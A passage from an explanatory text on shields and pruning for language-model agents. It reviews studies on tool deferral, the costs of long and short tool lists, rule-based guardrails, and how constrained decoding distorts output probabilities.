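The rewards apparently leave out the penalty for crashing, which makes the agent without a shield look better than it is. It is fairer to compare the shield that uses the true probabilities with the one re-estimated every 1,000 episodes, since their risks are about equal. Not knowing the probabilities lowers the reward by 11.6 points, which is more than half.

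No single interval for revising the shield works best in every task, much as in Tileworld. In a task with a predator to avoid, revising every 500 episodes gave a reward of −10.46, compared with 5.27 for every 1,000. In a task with several goals and hidden holes, the shorter interval did better, with a reward of 84.78 compared with 57.05. Reward often dropped temporarily after the first revision, because the policy had adapted to the old shield and now faced different choices.

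Assuming the worst value in each interval didn't always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early on and gathered data about it. That route then looked safer than alternatives with wide intervals, so the shield kept the agent on it. An "optimistic" shield, which assumes the best value in each interval, allows an action until the agent's experience indicates that it is unsafe. The paper suggests starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it during training, though this allows the most risk early in training, when the planner has the least data.

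Random exploration also collects the evidence slowly. In the earlier example, the engineers needed 1,055 trips without a slide before the shield would open the edge route. If the robot chooses among its three routes at random on 5% of deliveries, it takes the edge route once in 60 deliveries, so it needs about 63,000 deliveries. The engineers could instead lift the mask for a test and restore it after the first slide. If the robot slides on 3% of trips, the test lasts 33 trips on average and the robot loses about 52 points in total. If the square is dry, the robot gains 1.71 points on every trip from the start of the test.

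## Fewer tools and constrained output for language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary and samples one from the softmax of those logits, so it is a policy with a very large set of actions. An agent built on such a model also chooses among tools that the developer has described to it, such as "search_events" and "update_event" for a calendar. The model calls a tool by writing its name and arguments in a fixed format, and the surrounding program executes the call. A planner can prune the tools, the tokens or both.

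The program can restrict a tool by showing it to the model and refusing the call, which is an override, or by leaving the tool's description out of the prompt. Unlike a mask on a frozen policy, leaving out the description can change the odds among the remaining tools, because the model computes its logits from a prompt that includes the tool list.

### Tools that load on demand

Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documents a feature whose first versions date from November 2025 and gives two reasons for not listing every tool in the prompt. In a typical set-up with five services, the tool descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before Anthropic's model, Claude, does any work. Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool once there are more than 30 to 50. The developer can mark most tools as deferred, so that the prompt contains only a search tool and a few frequently used tools. When Claude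 needs another tool, it searches the catalogue, and the program adds up to five matching tools by default. This typically reduces the total length of the tool descriptions in the prompt by more than 85%.

A deferred tool is hidden but not barred, since the model can always search again. Deferral adds a step but preserves most of the option value. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that the practice was spreading from Anthropic's Claude Code to others, including OpenAI's Codex. One agent, Hermes, defers tools only when their descriptions would fill more than 10% of the model's context window.

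### What a long list costs

The limit of 30 to 50 tools is a rule of thumb, and the measured effects vary widely. The cleanest tests compare a short list of tools with a longer one, and both include every tool the task needs, so the longer list adds only unnecessary tools.

In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave four models 102 office tasks and 100 synthetic tools. Their filter uses each tool's requirements and outputs to compute the shortest chain of tools from the current state to the goal, and shows the model only the next one. To move a dentist appointment, the model first gets only "search_events", and once the search has returned the event's identifier, it gets only "update_event". The average success rate was 83% with all the tools available and 99% with the filter. But the filter selects each tool and the model only fills in the arguments, so the 99% is closer to a ceiling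 for pruning than to a typical result.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, the newest from July 2026, on prompts that listed only the relevant functions and on prompts that listed 128. Accuracy was 2.3 points lower on average with 128 functions listed, with ten models doing worse and four doing better. Each score rests on 31 tasks, so one task changes a score by 3.2 points and the results for individual models are mostly noise.

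Two other tests used real services connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the minimal set of tools for each task with lists of more than 220 and more than 550 tools. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) compared about eight tools with a full catalogue of 1,168.

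| Model | Tools listed | Success, short list | Success, long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 or 100 (office tasks) | 94% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 or 100 (office tasks) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minimal or 220+ | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minimal or 550+ | 62.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | Minimal or 220+ | 44.8% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | Minimal or 550+ | 44.8% | 31.6% |
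| MiniMax-M3 | About 8 or 1,168 | 44.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only or 128 | 77.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Relevant only or 128 | 87.1% | 90.3% |

The Qwen model did better with 220 tools than with the minimal set. Lei and colleagues think that the extra tools opened up solutions that the people who wrote the tasks hadn't thought of. If so, the minimal set had removed useful options. (GPT-5 fell from 68.1% to 23.4% in the same comparison, but with the longer list it also had to use a cruder way of calling tools, so the list can't take all the blame.)

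Comparisons between different tasks are less reliable because the tasks may also differ in difficulty. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), the tasks with more tools available were harder even for agents that worked only through the screen.

It isn't clear whether tools that resemble the right one lower accuracy more than unrelated tools do. Kamiński and colleagues used a small pool and varied the share of surplus tools that were look-alikes from none to all, and accuracy stayed flat. But in *ToolMATH* (2026), look-alikes lowered accuracy, especially on problems with many steps. A long list can also lead the model to call no tool. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the share of requests without a tool call rose from 8% to 19% as the list grew.

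### What a short list costs

In practice, a search program usually draws up the shortlist, and it can leave out a tool that the task needs. Suppose it keeps everything necessary with probability ρ, and the model then succeeds with probability s. If the model can't succeed without the missing tools, the short list is worth ρs. It beats a full list with a success rate of a only if

ρ > a/s

The assumption about missing tools is a good one. In Kamiński and colleagues' test, the agents succeeded in only one of 1,905 attempts at tasks whose tools the search had missed.

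For Claude 3.5 Haiku on the office tasks, a/s is 0.48/0.94, so a filter raises the success rate if it keeps the right tools just over half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4, a/s is 1, so no filter can raise its success rate, but a good one cuts the tokens it uses per task from 24,858 to 1,819. Babu and Iyer tested a simple filter that showed only the tools whose descriptions shared the most words with the task. Average success was 61% with five tools and 72% with ten, compared with 83% with all 100.

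For MiniMax-M3, the threshold is 36/44, or about 82%. When the search returned eight tools, they included every necessary tool on 48% of tasks, and the model's success rate was 24%. With 32 tools, that coverage rose to 75% and the success rate to 36.7%, about the same as with the whole catalogue. This success rate is slightly higher than the formula predicts, probably because the search did best on tasks with short chains of tools, which are also easier.

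Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide how many functions to show a language model for each request (*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*). It chose from 370 functions and showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 about two on average. When the right function was among those shown, Claude picked it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% when it always got five. But the shorter list included the right function less often, so Claude was right 71.7% of the time overall, compared with 73.3% with five.

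The first pair of percentages also makes the short list look better than it should, because the two figures cover different requests. On the 23 requests where the search ranked the right function between second and fifth, the model chose correctly 14 times with the list of five and about 11 times with the adaptive list.

### Fewer wrong choices or a shorter prompt

A longer list of tools gives the model more ways to go wrong. It also lengthens the prompt, which can hurt performance by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports performance losses of 13.9% to 85% on longer inputs, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information.

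If the problem is length, a planner can shorten the tool descriptions and leave every option open, but if the problem is the number of choices, the planner has to remove some tools.

One way to separate the effect of more options from that of a longer prompt is to pad the prompt with irrelevant text while keeping the options the same. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) did this with small open models, adding up to 7,520 tokens. On questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge test, padding changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +6.4 points on average, depending on the model. On a medical task, it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 6.5 points and of Phi-4-mini by 3.6. Padding didn't reproduce the steady decline that came from adding options. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) ran a similar control with up to 100 answer options. Padding hardly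 affected the Gemini models but greatly reduced the accuracy of some others.

More choices therefore hurt performance independently of length, and greater length hurts it further for some models and tasks. These experiments used answer options, however, and the effects may differ for tools. MiniMax-M3's eight-point loss with the full catalogue mixes the two effects. Replacing the surplus tool descriptions with irrelevant text of the same length would separate them, but nobody seems to have published that test on a current model.

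A short list of tools may still be preferable when the planner's return counts time or money. In the cloud study, Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to make a call when the prompt described 120 tools.

### Rules that refuse a call

A program can also check each call against rules as the agent runs. When the program blocks a call, the agent usually gets an error message and tries something else, which may be better or worse.

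*Sapien* (2026) describes a system that writes rules for each task before the agent starts. On 20 tasks with four models, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with the rules and 45 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 5 failed two more tasks with the rules. Wrong guesses by the rule-writer about data or a workflow it couldn't see in advance often led to such failures. Claude Sonnet completed one more task with the rules, which kept it on course where it had run out of turns without them.

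*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested rules on 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks, with four attempts at each. The rules preserved task success while raising running time by less than 7% and the cost of using the model by less than 4%.

Other results favor rules more, partly because of how they count success. On airline tasks, an agent with the rule system in *Soteria* (2026) broke no rules and completed 50.8% of tasks, more than the same agent without a guardrail. But the score counts a task only if the agent obeyed the rules, so the unrestricted agent got no credit for tasks it completed by breaking one. That score suits a planner whose reward includes the rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules kept the agent from completing some tasks. Allowing up to eight attempts at a plan instead of three raised success to 60%.

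Rules can raise ordinary task success when they block a mistake that the agent can't undo. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the example of a wrong database change, which can make the task impossible to complete even though the agent receives no error. This is a dead end like those on the bridge. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured rule-based gates on a customer-service benchmark and found no significant effect.

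Rules can also hinder agents that weren't going to break them. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a shield around a small model refused an average of 4.6 calls per harmless episode. The shield mainly disrupted runs that would have had no violations without it.

### Masking tokens

Constrained decoding applies a mask to individual tokens. The developer supplies a grammar that defines acceptable outputs. It might require valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, with a date in one field and a number in another. As *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) explains, a parser reads the model's output so far and returns the tokens that may come next, and the program masks the rest. Like the water tank's shield, this mask accounts for later steps, blocking every token that provably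 leads outside the grammar.

At each step, the tokens the grammar allows keep their relative probabilities, but whole outputs do not. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either A or B, and the grammar requires them to differ. Without the grammar, the model starts with A 80% of the time. It then writes A 95% of the time after an A and 80% of the time after a B.

| Output | Model's own probability | Correct share among valid outputs | Share with step-by-step masking |
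|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.76 | – | – |
| AB | 0.04 | 20% | 80% |
| BA | 0.16 | 80% | 20% |
| BB | 0.04 | – | – |

Both A and B can begin a valid output, so the mask does nothing at the first step, and the model writes A 80% of the time. The mask then forces it to write B, which it would otherwise have done only 5% of the time. The masked model produces AB four times as often as BA, although the unmasked model prefers BA by four to one. Always taking the most likely token doesn't help, since that also gives AB.

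The general formula appears in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026). If αₜ is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t, masking produces the output x with probability

P(x) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · αₙ)

For AB this is 0.04/(1 × 0.05) = 0.8, and for BA it is 0.16/(1 × 0.8) = 0.2. The formula inflates the probability of outputs in which the mask forces the model to choose unlikely tokens, because their α's are small. The distortion can grow with every such step. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a longer example in which a model writes five binary digits at random and the grammar allows any string that starts with 1, plus 00000. Each of the 17 valid strings should be equally likely, but with masking, half of all outputs are 00000.

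The natural target is to preserve the model's original relative probabilities among valid outputs, as *AdapTrack* (2025) states formally. The simplest way to do this is to let the model write freely, discard the output if it is invalid, and try again. This takes five attempts on average in the two-token example, but it could take millions with a strict grammar and a long output.

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed an approach that needs less computation, called grammar-aligned decoding, according to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026). Their algorithm, ASAp, samples repeatedly under the grammar and adjusts the token probabilities as it goes. Producing AB once shows that only 5% of the model's probability after A was usable, so ASAp cuts the weight of A from 0.8 to 0.04. After producing BA once, it cuts the weight of B from 0.2 to 0.16. It then starts with A 20%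 of the time, which is correct. *TreeCoder* (2025) lists two other methods that also converge to the right distribution, and all of them need extra computation. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) accept some distortion in return for speed, and report that on the tasks they tried, their method does about as well as methods with no distortion.

The distortion's effect on return depends on whether the model's preference for BA is correct. If it is, masking discards useful knowledge. Undoing the distortion would also restore a mistaken preference.

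### Format restrictions and reasoning

Tam and colleagues found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that constrained JSON output made the models they tested worse at reasoning tasks and better at classification. Looser format instructions generally did less harm. Answers that the scoring program couldn't parse weren't the main cause of the lower reasoning scores.

The software company dottxt, which makes tools for constrained decoding, disputed this in a reply called *Say What You Mean*. The company objected that the prompts for the restricted and unrestricted answers weren't equally good. When it repeated some of the tests with more closely matched prompts, the restricted answers did slightly better.

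The two sides may be describing different masks. A format with room only for a final number stops the model from writing out its working, which is the same mistake as removing "look" from the text adventure. Adding a field for the working before the answer lets the model write it out. Many current models also reason in a separate passage first, which a grammar applied only to the final answer doesn't constrain. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* similarly conditions the constrained output on a draft.

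A constraint can also clash with the way a model divides text into tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) showed that this can lower accuracy significantly, because a poorly designed mask forces the model to split a word into pieces it would normally never use. The remedy is a mask that enforces the same grammar but interferes less with the model's usual tokens.

More recent evidence suggests that the effect depends on how well the format suits the model. Besides varying the number of tools, Patel and colleagues compared calling them as JSON with calling them through a short Python script, on 309 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra were each 10.6 points more accurate with Python. Three older OpenAI models were 20 to 27 points less accurate with Python, because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and the scripts crashed. Patel and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Yang, Yu and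 Desell, in which restricting coding agents to acting through code changed their pass rates by less than three points. These results give little support to a general claim that strict formats damage reasoning, but a developer who switches format without testing it on her own model could lose a quarter of her successes.

### Stronger models

The pruning test predicts that removing wrong tools helps a strong model less than a weak one. If the right tool is worth 1 and every other tool is worth 0, a model that picks the right tool with probability a gains 1 − a when the planner removes all the wrong ones. If the planner removes the right tool by mistake, the model loses a.

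Some of the data fit the first prediction. On the office tasks, the ideal filter nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate but did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's. In *LongFuncEval* (2025), large tool catalogues barely affected GPT-4o but lowered Mistral-large's performance by up to 94%. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, a well-matched decoding constraint helped Gemma-2-2B more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

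In other results, newer or more capable models did not clearly handle large catalogues better. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a perfect score on the office tasks with all 100 tools, while Nova 2 Pro Preview scored only 83%. In *JTPRO* (2026), doubling the catalogue from 500 to 1,000 tools reduced GPT-5's rate of picking the right tool from 73.0% to 67.7%, a larger drop than GPT-4o mini's, from 63.8% to 61.1%. However, GPT-5's overall success barely changed, from 62.7% to 62.4%. Among the 14 models that Patel and colleagues tested with 128 functions, newer ones weren't clearly steadier than older ones, but 31 tasks per model were too few to reveal a moderate trend. Models have improved since most of these tests, but so far catalogues have grown as well.

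The second prediction has better support. When Kamiński and colleagues replaced the hand-picked tools with eight that a search program chose, the strongest model's performance fell the most.

| Model | Hand-picked tools | Eight tools from a search | Points lost | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 21.3% | 16.0 | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.7% | 24.7% | 18.0 | 42% |
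| MiniMax-M3 | 44.0% | 24.0% | 20.0 | 45% |
| Qwen | 54.0% | 30.7% | 23.3 | 43% |

The last column is nearly constant. The search left out the same tools for every model, so each lost about the same fraction of its successes, and the model with the most successes lost the greatest number.
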